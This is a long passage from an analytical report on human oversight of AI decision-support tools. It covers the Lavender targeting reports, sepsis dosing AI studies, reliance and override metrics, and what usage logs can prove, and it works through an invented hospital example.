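The best-known argument over how long people spend checking AI outputs concerns Israeli military targeting in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure it was male (summarised in Longreads, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), the sources said that the list had included as many as 37,000 people at one point and that intelligence officers knew the system was only 90% accurate. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

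The IDF rejected this description in its reply to the Guardian, denying that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of each target. An intelligence official quoted by the NZ Herald also said an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the army's data-processing systems.

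The two accounts could both be accurate, because a directive establishes what analysts ought to do, while the anonymous sources described what they did. If the sources are right, the check was brief, but its worse flaw was that confirming a target is male can expose a mistake only when the person marked is a woman. A man wrongly marked as a militant would pass however long the officer spent confirming his sex. If analysts did examine the underlying intelligence independently, they had at least a chance of finding such mistakes.

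*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. The useful records would be fairly mundane: how many targets each officer reviewed per shift, what information was on the screen, and how many targets officers rejected. The number reviewed per shift would by itself put an upper limit on the average time per target.

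### Hazard analysis of the AI Clinician

Researchers have studied the user's role unusually closely for the AI Clinician, the sepsis system mentioned earlier. It learned from past intensive care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Doctors disagree about the best doses. Mortality was lower when doctors' doses matched the system's suggestions, but *Precision medicine in sepsis* cautions that this association does not show that following the system helps.

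Even without a correct dose to compare against, experts can name some that are clearly dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and published research to define four dangerous actions. They then counted how often doctors in a large database of intensive care records had taken each one when the situation arose:

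| Dangerous action | How often doctors took it |
|---|---|
| Giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure | 53.7% |
| Giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| Giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 53.8% |
| Giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 37.4% |

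The AI Clinician recommended three of these actions less often than doctors took them, and the difference for the fourth, giving no fluid, was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty for all four. The new version recommended them 12% less often than doctors took them.

This makes the advice safer without testing anyone's response to it. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* makes the same criticism of the general approach, saying that it concentrates on the AI function and does not fully address how clinicians interact with it. The doctors also left low blood pressure largely untreated in more than half of the recorded cases, so they may not object when a tool recommends doing so. Some of them probably had good reasons that the database doesn't contain, such as a dying patient's choice of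 comfort over treatment. Interviews could help establish whether the definition of danger is too broad or doctors are a weak safeguard against this error.

*Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) includes the user in its analysis of a related sepsis model. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers mapped the steps from screening the patient to giving the drug. For each step, they asked what would happen if someone omitted the action, did it unnecessarily, did it wrongly or did it late. They listed 19 possible causes of one hazard, a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, including a kinked line, a nurse's arithmetic error and automation bias leading a doctor to accept a sharp change that the model recommended.

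Jia then measured how often the model would put doctors in that position. The model recommended at least one very large jump between consecutive doses for 35% of 2,160 test patients, whereas doctors had made such a jump for 3%. Retraining reduced the model's rate to 8%. For the remaining jumps, the analysis relies on other barriers, including nurses who query a strange dose and explanations that help the doctor judge the recommendation. Jia also designed the workflow so that doctors record their own dose before they see the model's, which would let a later trial measure how often the advice changes a correct decision into a wrong one.

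### Doctors faced with unsafe advice

In the later simulation, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors each treated six simulated sepsis patients in a mock ward. For each patient, the doctor examined a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, prescribed both drugs, and then saw a recommendation on a screen and could revise the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

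Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The 92% in the abstract also includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice. The difference matters for a safety case because the higher figure depends on somebody senior being available. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so on a night shift without a consultant they would lose much of their protection.

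The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 75% to 91%, so even these doctors fell short of the catch rate that the invented hospital needs. Most of the conditions also favoured catching errors. The doctors had no time pressure, had formed their own view before seeing the advice, and knew that nobody had yet evaluated the AI on live patients. A third of the advice was unsafe, compared with 2% at the invented hospital, and the errors were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the result. However, intensive care doctors normally set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the dose, so prescribing an hourly dose directly was unfamiliar and may have made errors harder to spot.

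Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If the invented hospital's doctors behaved the same way, they would stop 1,660 of the 2,000 dangerous recommendations a year and 28,420 of the 98,000 safe ones, or about 17 safe doses for every dangerous one. In sepsis, a doctor can reject one safe dose in favour of another, so not all of these rejections would do harm, but they would take up time. Few hospitals would keep a tool whose users rejected so much good advice, so a catch rate that depends on this much scepticism may not last.

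Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging about 960 fixations compared with 700, but they did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more. They had examined the patient beforehand, so they may have remembered enough to judge the dose. A doctor who sees the tool's dose first would not have that memory. The doctors also did not pay clearly more attention to the on-screen explanations when the advice was unsafe, although Nagendran and colleagues note that 19 doctors were too few to exclude a difference. This finding gives little support to a safety argument like Jia's that counts explanations as a barrier.

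Colleagues had little influence in this setting. A member of the research team, playing the bedside nurse, tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it.

In a newer experiment with a different AI system, doctors did better than the poor advice they were given but still often missed the optimal treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first found that the system's recommendations were better overall than the treatment 6,928 patients had received, but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care doctors six complex cases. Doctors who saw a plain recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if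 they had always followed it.

Clinicians may also want help most with complex cases. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians who discussed a sepsis case were sceptical of AI for routine steps and more receptive to it for complicated ones. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but a hospital should find out whether its own doctors rely on the tool most in the cases where it is weakest.

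### Estimating error rates from task conditions

Human reliability analysis is a way to estimate the probability of human error without an experiment. Engineers developed it mainly for nuclear power stations, where they needed these probabilities for their fault trees. The analyst classifies the task, looks up a basic error probability, and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure or poor displays.

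In HEART, a method that J. C. Williams proposed in 1986, each unfavourable condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the full effect applies:

error probability = basic probability × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

If several conditions apply, the analyst multiplies by one such bracket for each. Suppose an analyst classes the doctor's check in the invented example as a fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention. HEART gives such tasks a basic probability of 0.09. A shortage of time for detecting errors has a multiplier of 11. If the analyst judges that 20% of this effect applies, the bracket equals 3 and the doctor misses 27% of errors, for a catch rate of 73%. Another analyst might class the same check as a routine, highly practised task, with a basic probability of 0.02. The same adjustment then gives a miss rate of 6% and a catch rate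 of 94%. The hospital's assumption therefore looks nearly right or badly wrong depending on how the analyst classes the task.

A deeper problem with applying these figures to AI advice is that they mostly describe people who skip a step, misread a dial or press the wrong switch. A doctor who accepts a plausible but wrong dose makes a different kind of error. Her chance of making it depends on how convincing the wrong dose looks and how often the tool has been right before, neither of which the basic probabilities measured.

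An older method, from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, accounts for one failure making another more likely. If a person working independently would miss an error with probability N, the method raises this to (1 + 19N)/20 for low dependence and (1 + N)/2 for high dependence. With N at 5%, the miss rate becomes about 10% or about 53%. This is the right kind of correction for a doctor who checks a tool, since the same bad data may cause both to make errors. But the analyst has to choose the level of dependence by judgement, and for a new tool nobody knows what it is.

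The method is more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting a catch rate. An analyst who works through it will notice that the night shift combines time pressure, inexperience and no second opinion, and can recommend testing that shift first.

### How far domain analysis can take the hospital

Domain analysis can refute an assumption. The time budget shows that the invented hospital's doctors can't check every recommendation, so any safety argument that depends on them doing so is false before the tool goes live. The analysis can also make a narrower assumption plausible. Doctors who know the drug, see the dose before signing and are free to change it could well catch most tenfold overdoses. And it can predict where the safeguard will fail, in this case on doses calculated from old kidney results, especially at night.

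Task diagrams and interviews can't show whether doctors catch 95% of obvious errors or 83%. At the invented hospital, where 1,000 of the dangerous recommendations are obvious, that difference amounts to 120 patients a year. Finding the catch rate requires measuring what doctors do when the tool is wrong.

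## Choosing a measure of reliance

The results of the invented hospital's tests of its doctors can look safe under one measure and dangerous under another. The measures use up to four facts about each case: what the user decided before seeing the advice, what the tool advised, what the user finally decided, and the reference answer. Live records usually include only the advice and the final decision.

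### Eight ways a case can go

Suppose the invented hospital tests its doctors on 200 prescriptions. For each one, a doctor enters a dose, sees the tool's recommendation and then enters a final dose. Two pharmacists have already agreed on the right dose, and any recommendation that differs from theirs counts as wrong, even if it isn't dangerous. The hospital has deliberately included 30 wrong recommendations (15%), a higher rate than the tool's in practice.

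Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), sort such cases into eight patterns, according to whether the initial decision, the advice and the final decision are right (1) or wrong (0):

| Pattern | Initial decision | Advice | Final decision | Cases in the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 130 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 30 |
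| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 12 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

Cabitza and colleagues call pattern 100 misuse and pattern 010 disuse. When a decision has more than two possible answers, the codes don't record whether two wrong answers were the same. In the ten cases coded 000, the doctor and the tool chose the same wrong dose, but different wrong doses would have received the same code.

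### What the common ratios measure

All the common ratios can be calculated from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all cases | Advice, final decision | How often do decision and advice match? | 178/200 = 89% |
| Accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all cases | Final decision, reference answer | How often is the final decision right? | 172/200 = 86% |
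| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements | Initial decision, advice, final decision | How often do users who disagree give way? | 38/60 = 63% |
| Relative AI reliance | 011 cases ÷ (011 + 010 cases) | All four | How often does right advice correct a user's mistake? | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance | 101 cases ÷ (101 + 100 cases) | All four | How often do users who are right resist wrong advice? | 12/20 = 0.60 |
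| Catch rate | Wrong outputs not acted on ÷ all wrong outputs | Advice, final decision, reference answer | How much wrong advice do users stop? | 12/30 = 40% |

Doctors agreed with the tool 89% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 75% before the advice to 86% after it, slightly better than the tool's own 85%. Neither result shows that in eight of the 20 cases where the tool contradicted a doctor who had the right dose, the doctor switched to a wrong one. The agreement figure also overstates how much doctors relied on the tool, because in 70% of cases they had already chosen its dose before they saw it.

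The two relative measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). They leave out every case in which the user and the AI agree at the start, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Relative self-reliance therefore excludes the ten cases in which the doctor and the tool made the same mistake, whereas the catch rate counts them as misses.

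The hospital's safety claim is about the catch rate, because the patient gets the wrong dose whether or not the doctor would have chosen it without the tool. If the hospital reported 0.60 as its catch rate, it would overstate the true figure by half. Relative self-reliance better measures the harm the tool adds. Without the tool, doctors would have avoided eight of the 18 wrong doses that got through.

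Agreement and accuracy also depend on how often the tool is wrong. If only 2% of the recommendations were wrong and doctors responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the test, agreement and accuracy would both be about 93%, but the catch rate would still be 40%.

The two relative measures have to be read together, because a doctor who always follows the tool scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a doctor who never follows it scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 0.39 (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance barely changed, at 0.69. The switch fraction would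 have shown that people switched to the AI's answer more often, but not that the increase came mainly when the advice was right.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The invented hospital's doctors meet this definition because they scored 86% with advice, compared with 75% alone and 85% for the AI alone, even though they stopped only 12 of 30 wrong doses. The definition suits a study of whether people and AI work well together, but a hospital can't use it to support a claim about catching errors.

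### Advice about numbers

The ratios above treat a decision as either matching the advice or not. With a numerical decision, a user can also move part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a doctor first chooses 100 mg, the tool recommends 140 mg and the doctor settles on 130 mg, the doctor has moved 30 mg of the 40 mg towards the advice, and the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A doctor who ignores the tool scores 0, and one who adopts its dose scores 1. Calculating this requires the initial decision, the advice and the final decision, but no reference answer. The score is therefore 0.75 whether the right dose was 140 mg or 100 mg, so a safety test should report it separately for right and wrong advice.

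The measure is also undefined if the doctor's first dose equals the tool's, and a small difference between them can produce very large values. Averages can mislead too, since an average of 0.5 could mean that every doctor moved halfway or that half of them adopted the tool's dose and the rest ignored it. Some papers print the formula with absolute values, which removes the minus sign when a user moves away from the advice. A doctor who reacted to the 140 mg recommendation by cutting the dose to 70 mg would then also score 0.75.

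### Three meanings of over-reliance

"Over-reliance rate" can mean different things in different papers. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three views of appropriate reliance, and the results of the invented test look different under each.

Ten of the experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the advice, the final decision and the right answer. Under this view, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, whatever the user thought beforehand. The doctors did this in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%. Another ten experiments used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, under which only a user who started out right can over-rely. The doctors started out right in 20 of the 30 cases and over-relied in 8 of those, or 40%. The remaining two experiments used the dominance view, which uses all eight patterns and labels each one beneficial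 or detrimental. It separates the eight doses that were right until the doctors accepted wrong advice from the ten that were wrong from the start. Its terms can be confusing, because a user's switch from a wrong answer to right advice is called "beneficial over-reliance".

The review's appendix adds another version, which divides the cases in which advice turned a right decision into a wrong one by all initial disagreements. This gives 8 of 60, or 13%. The appendix also inverts the weight-of-advice formula, so the doctor who moved from 100 to 130 mg would score 1.33. Anyone comparing a hospital's result with a published one should check the formula, especially the denominator.

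### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

A doctor who follows eight harmful suggestions may be following the tool too often in general. Or she may follow it about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. The remedies differ, and the framework that Guo and colleagues propose separates the two problems. They define the reliance level as the probability that the final decision matches the advice when the user's own answer was different:

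reliance level = P(final decision = advice | initial decision ≠ advice)

In the invented test, this is the switch fraction, 63%. Guo and colleagues then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the same information as the user, knows how likely the user and the AI are to be right in each case, and picks the better of their two answers. Their method compares four scores, which for the invented test are:

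- **Baseline, 85%:** the better result of always keeping the doctor's answer (75%) and always taking the tool's (85%).
- **Benchmark, 95%:** the rational decision-maker's result if she can tell who is right in every disagreement. Only the ten shared mistakes remain.
- **Benchmark at the doctors' reliance level, 94%:** her result if she has to follow the tool in exactly 38 disagreements, as the doctors did, but can choose which 38.
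- **Actual result, 86%.**

The gap between benchmark and baseline, 10 points, is the most that combining doctor and tool could add. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of it:

reliance loss = (95 − 94) / 10 = 0.1

discrimination loss = (94 − 86) / 10 = 0.8

The doctors followed the tool in 38 disagreements, slightly below the ideal number of 40, so nearly all the loss came from following it in the wrong cases. Telling them to trust it less would prevent some harmful switches but also some helpful ones. They need something that helps them tell good advice from bad, such as the date of the kidney result beside the dose.

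Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that over-reliance stopped explanations from helping. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Misjudging which of its answers to accept reduced it far more.

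The framework corrects two weaknesses of the simpler ratios. Relative self-reliance scores users by outcomes, whereas the framework doesn't penalise a switch that the rational decision-maker would also have made. The ratios also count all errors equally. Guo and colleagues instead score decisions by payoff, so a hospital could weight a tenfold overdose much more heavily than a slightly low dose.

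The benchmark is hard to estimate, however. The 95% figure is correct only if a perfectly rational doctor could recognise every wrong recommendation, which is impossible if some errors are undetectable. Guo and colleagues treat a figure of this kind as an upper bound and also calculate a lower one by grouping similar cases and choosing the best policy for each group. The doctors' discrimination loss would be smaller with the lower benchmark, because some of the errors were never detectable. The framework also assumes that users choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it can't describe a doctor who compromises on 130 mg.

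### What the measures show about clinicians

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), applied a set of measures to four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians, who all recorded a diagnosis before and after seeing AI advice. Their Influence Index is the rise in agreement with the AI, after a correction for matches that would occur by chance:

Influence Index = corrected agreement (final decision, AI) − corrected agreement (initial decision, AI)

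Radiologists' final decisions matched the AI's 71% of the time in the study of knee MRI scans, and orthopaedists' matched 72% of the time in the study of spinal X-rays. The agreement rates were nearly the same, but the Influence Index was about zero for the MRI scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. The X-ray figure is imprecise because it comes from only seven doctors and 12 images.

The radiologists changed 6% of their decisions after seeing the AI's advice. Half of those changes brought them into agreement with the AI and half moved them away from it, so the index was zero. That doesn't mean they ignored the advice, though some of the changes may have been second thoughts after another look at the scan.

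Some of the newer measures come with thresholds that are too lenient for a safety claim. Campagner and colleagues measure automation bias as an odds ratio, where N is the number of cases and n with a code is the number in that pattern:

automation bias = [n₁₀₀ / (N − n₁₀₀)] ÷ [n₁₀₁ / (N − n₁₀₁)]

The invented test gives (8/192) ÷ (12/188), or 0.65. Any value below or close to 1 is interpreted as no significant sign of automation bias, but at a value of 1, users who were right gave in to wrong advice half the time. A value of 0.65 therefore shouldn't reassure a hospital that needs doctors to catch 95% of dangerous doses.

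Another measure from Cabitza and colleagues errs in the opposite direction. They report that only 28% of decisions across six sets of diagnostic cases showed appropriate reliance, and suggest treating anything below 30% as poor. When the clinician and the AI were both right from the start, their formula counts the case as appropriate reliance only if the clinician became more confident after seeing the advice. If nobody's confidence changed in the invented test, the doctors would score 21%, and handling all 60 disagreements perfectly would raise this only to 30%. A low score may therefore mean that clinicians were already right and confident.

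Switch fractions vary widely among clinicians. In the studies that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements. The fraction was far higher in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 eardrum images without help, and again three months later with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings, and in 395 of these (79.2%) their later diagnosis matched the AI's.

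| Group | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Disagreements resolved in the AI's favour | Right when they rejected the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% | 42.3% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% | 46.7% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% | 16.7% |

A switch fraction is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the users and the AI each were. The 79.2% figure doesn't necessarily show blind acceptance, because the AI alone was right on 95% of the images, and all three groups would have done better by always following it. In the knee MRI study, the AI was 80% accurate and the radiologists 79%, so the radiologists had much less reason to defer to it.

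An AI this accurate also makes few errors with which to test users. The eardrum AI misdiagnosed only five of the 100 images. Relative self-reliance on those five was about 0.7, calculated from the counts that Yi and colleagues published, so clinicians who had been right ended up wrong roughly three times in ten. Five images are far too few to show how clinicians respond to the AI's errors in general, so the invented hospital added extra wrong advice to its test.

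### Does asking first change the answer?

Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance, weight of advice and the framework of Guo and colleagues all require the user's initial decision. Most researchers get it by asking for a decision, showing the advice and asking again, as in 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis. This procedure may change the behaviour they want to measure. On a ward, the tool may display its dose before the doctor has thought of one. In a study that asks for her dose first, she must examine the case before seeing the advice, and may then be reluctant to abandon her answer.

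The objection has some experimental support. Fogliato and colleagues asked people online to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. One group saw the AI's prediction with the question, while the other made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. There was no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal (a lower reliance loss) but were no better at recognising when it was right (their discrimination loss was slightly higher). If doctors react in the same way, a test that asks for their answer first will make their reliance look closer to the ideal than it is on the ward.

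Yi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving three months between the readings, but the gap made it harder to tell which changes in diagnosis were due to the AI. Clinicians using the AI got 46 diagnoses wrong that they had got right at the first reading. In 33 of those cases their first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so the advice can hardly have misled them. Yi and colleagues attribute these errors to ordinary variation between readings. The same variation, along with anything the trainees learned in three months, must account for some of the 395 switches to the AI's diagnosis.

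The hospital can avoid the objection for its main claim, because measuring the catch rate doesn't require an initial decision. It can show doctors the recommendation exactly as the tool does on the ward and count how many wrong doses they sign. It needs initial decisions only to find out how many of those errors the tool caused. If the real tool asks for the doctor's dose before showing its own, as in the workflow Jia designed for sepsis, asking first is part of the behaviour being measured.

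### Work with no single recommendation

None of these measures fits a chatbot that helps someone write a report or a program over several hours. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure instead how much of the work a person hands over. Software turns a recording of the person's screen, mouse and keyboard into a list of steps. For each step that involved AI, a language model estimates the steps an average person would have needed without it. If the person took n steps and would have needed m, then:

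Offloading Score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a doctor writes a discharge letter in 12 steps with a drafting tool, and the model estimates that it would take 20 steps without the tool. The score is the estimated share of steps saved, which is 8/20, or 0.40.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who built small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and the rest had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group a higher score. The one-hour group scored 0.451 and the four-hour group 0.308 (p = 0.018). The share of the final code that came from the AI was also higher in the one-hour group, at 15.2% against 5.2%, but not significantly so (p = 0.072). The share of steps that involved AI, a simpler figure from the same recordings, separated the groups almost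 as well as the score did, at 16.4% against 9.7% (p = 0.03), so there is little evidence that the estimated steps improve on a plain count.

The score's main weakness is that its m describes work that nobody did. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of the estimated steps plausible, but plausible steps may differ from what a given user would have done. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that people's skills and habits vary widely, and that counting steps may miss mental effort that isn't visible on the screen.

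A high score also does not necessarily mean something is wrong. Developers with higher scores tended to understand their own programs less well, but the correlation was weak (−0.145). It strengthened to −0.44 only after the researchers excluded the roughly 30% of participants who had handed over a lot of work and still understood the result. Some of these participants had used the AI to learn. For a discharge letter, the hospital would still have to check whether the doctor removed the draft's mistakes. It can treat each factual statement in the draft as an output and calculate a catch rate for the wrong ones.

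### Matching the measure to the assumption

The assumption in the safety analysis determines which measure the hospital needs. The table below omits the agreement fraction because none of the assumptions it lists depends on doctors and the tool merely reaching the same decision.

| User assumption | Suitable measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors catch at least 95% of dangerous recommendations | Catch rate, for dangerous recommendations only | Advice, final decision, reference answer |
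| Doctors act on correct recommendations | Share of correct recommendations followed (160/170, or 94%, in the invented test) | Advice, final decision, reference answer |
| The tool corrects doctors' mistakes | Relative AI reliance | Initial decision, advice, final decision, reference answer |
| The tool doesn't talk doctors out of right decisions | Relative self-reliance | Initial decision, advice, final decision, reference answer |
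| Doctors adjust a dose towards good advice and not towards bad | Weight of advice, reported separately for right and wrong advice | Initial, recommended and final doses, reference answer |
| Doctors can tell good advice from bad | Discrimination loss | Initial decision, advice, final decision, reference answer, the information doctors saw, a value for each outcome |
| Doctors decide better with the tool than without it | Difference in accuracy | Final decisions with and without the tool, reference answers |
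| Doctors do most of the work on a letter themselves | Offloading Score | Recording of the work, estimate of the steps needed without AI |
| Doctors remove mistakes from drafted letters | Catch rate, for wrong statements in the draft | Draft, final letter, reference answer for each statement |
| No doctor uses the adult dosing tool for a child | Number of uses for children | Patient's age at each use |

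## What usage logs show and what they leave out

A usage log automatically records what a tool displayed and what users did in it. It covers every doctor on every shift, including night shifts that a formal test may miss. It also counts overrides, where users reject or change an output, and that count alone can sometimes show that a safety assumption is false. The log doesn't show which recommendations were wrong, so a hospital can't use it to calculate what share of them doctors caught.

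### What to record for each case

The hypothetical hospital should be able to trace each prescription from the tool's calculation to the dose the patient received. The table lists the events it must log to do this, the strongest conclusion each event supports, and another possible explanation for the same log entry.

| Event | Strongest conclusion | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and model version | This version of the tool calculated this dose | The dose never reached a screen |
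| Display, with the time | The dose was on the screen before the doctor signed | She was talking to the patient and didn't look |
| Opening the details | Somebody opened the explanation of the dose | He opens every panel in turn |
| Time on screen | The doctor spent no longer than this reading the output | She answered the phone and left the screen open |
| Sources opened | Somebody opened the kidney result through the tool | He needed the value for a letter |
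| Acceptance | The doctor signed for the recommended dose | She had chosen that dose before she looked |
| Edit | The doctor changed the output | He rounded the dose to fit the tablets in stock |
| Override | The doctor rejected the output | The dose was right, but the patient refused the drug |
| Override reason | The doctor selected this reason | It was first on the list |
| Final decision | The signed prescription contained this dose | A pharmacist had phoned beforehand to correct it |
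| Later reversal | Somebody changed the dose after the doctor signed | The patient's kidneys got worse overnight |

Missing events often support firmer conclusions than recorded ones. A doctor who opened the kidney result may not have read it. But if nobody opened it and no other screen shows it, she didn't check it on the computer for that prescription. Similarly, if she signed four seconds after the dose appeared, she can't have done a 90-second check in between, although she may have checked the patient's results earlier on the ward round.

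The hospital should use the prescription record to identify the doctor's final decision, because a doctor can accept a dose in the tool and then change it on another screen. It should also record whether a serious warning was still unresolved when the doctor finished. The "left in red" measure at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, is based on the same idea.

The version number lets the hospital check its assumption separately after each update. For tools built on language models, the version should include the prompt, the standing instructions that the hospital or supplier gives the model.

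### What an override rate can prove

Suppose a share *e* of the tool's recommendations is dangerous, and doctors catch a share *d* of those. Every catch is an override, so:

override rate ≥ e × d

In the invented example, 2% of recommendations are dangerous, and the safety analysis assumes that doctors catch 95% of those. If that assumption holds, doctors must override at least 1.9% of all recommendations (0.02 × 0.95). If they accept more than 98.1%, the assumption is false, and the hospital can establish this without working out which of the year's recommendations were dangerous.

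Rearranging the formula gives the highest catch rate that is compatible with the log:

d ≤ override rate / e

For the tool's 100,000 recommendations a year, different acceptance rates leave the following possibilities:

| Acceptance rate | Overrides a year | Possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 500 | 0–25% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 0–50% |
| 98.1% | 1,900 | 0–95% |
| 93% | 7,000 | 0–100% |

With 2,000 dangerous doses among 100,000 recommendations, a 99% acceptance rate means that doctors overrode 1,000 recommendations and caught at most half of the dangerous doses. At a 93% acceptance rate, they overrode 7,000, which could include all of the dangerous doses or none of them.

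A high override rate can't confirm the assumption either, unless doctors override so many recommendations that the tool is useless to them. Doctors could override all 98,000 safe recommendations without catching a single dangerous one. The count alone would prove that they caught 1,900 dangerous doses only if they overrode at least 99,900 of the 100,000 recommendations.

The calculation depends on two conditions. The first is that the hospital knows *e*, the share of recommendations that are dangerous, for the same period and version of the tool. If *e* were only 1%, the 1,000 overrides could include every dangerous recommendation, and 99% acceptance wouldn't show that clinicians had accepted any of them. To estimate *e*, experts have to judge a sample of recommendations against the full patient record, so the log can't replace all of the clinical work.

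The log must also include corrections that doctors make outside the tool. A doctor might close the tool and type a different dose directly into the prescribing system. If the log counts that as an acceptance, the hospital will underestimate its overrides and may reject a true assumption.

Small counts can also mislead. A doctor who receives 80 recommendations in a shift and catches 95% of the dangerous ones would still catch none in about one shift in five, because some shifts contain hardly any dangerous recommendations. But if she had no overrides in ten shifts, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, provided that her patients' recommendations were dangerous as often as everyone else's.

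The hospital can make the test stricter by excluding overrides that could not have stopped a dangerous dose. Suppose doctors changed the dose by less than 10% in 5,600 of the 7,000 overrides, too little to make a dangerous dose safe. Only the other 1,400 could then have stopped a dangerous dose, so the catch rate is at most 70%. The hospital can therefore refute the assumption by combining the 93% acceptance rate with the size of each change, though the acceptance rate alone was not enough.

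### When overriding is the right response

Hospitals have studied overrides of medication alerts since at least 2000. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, such as a warning about two drugs that interact, and doctors reject many of them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In the studies where experts judged the overrides, they found between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

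The override rate is a poor measure of whether the overrides are appropriate. Two of the reviewed studies covered alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. In one, outpatient doctors overrode 78.2% of the alerts, and reviewers considered 29.4% of those overrides appropriate. In the other, intensive care doctors overrode 97.1%, and reviewers considered 87.5% appropriate. Someone who saw only the logs would probably have worried more about the intensive care unit, even though a larger share of its overrides was judged appropriate.

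One reason for high override rates is that many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. They judged 28 of the alerts (7.3%) clinically appropriate and 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. The researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts across the whole department may have been appropriate more often. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and less on which responses were appropriate.

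Doctors wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts. The 92.4% figure is still high because most alerts were irrelevant and doctors were right to ignore them. This problem can't be detected from the overall override rate, which depends almost entirely on the irrelevant alerts.

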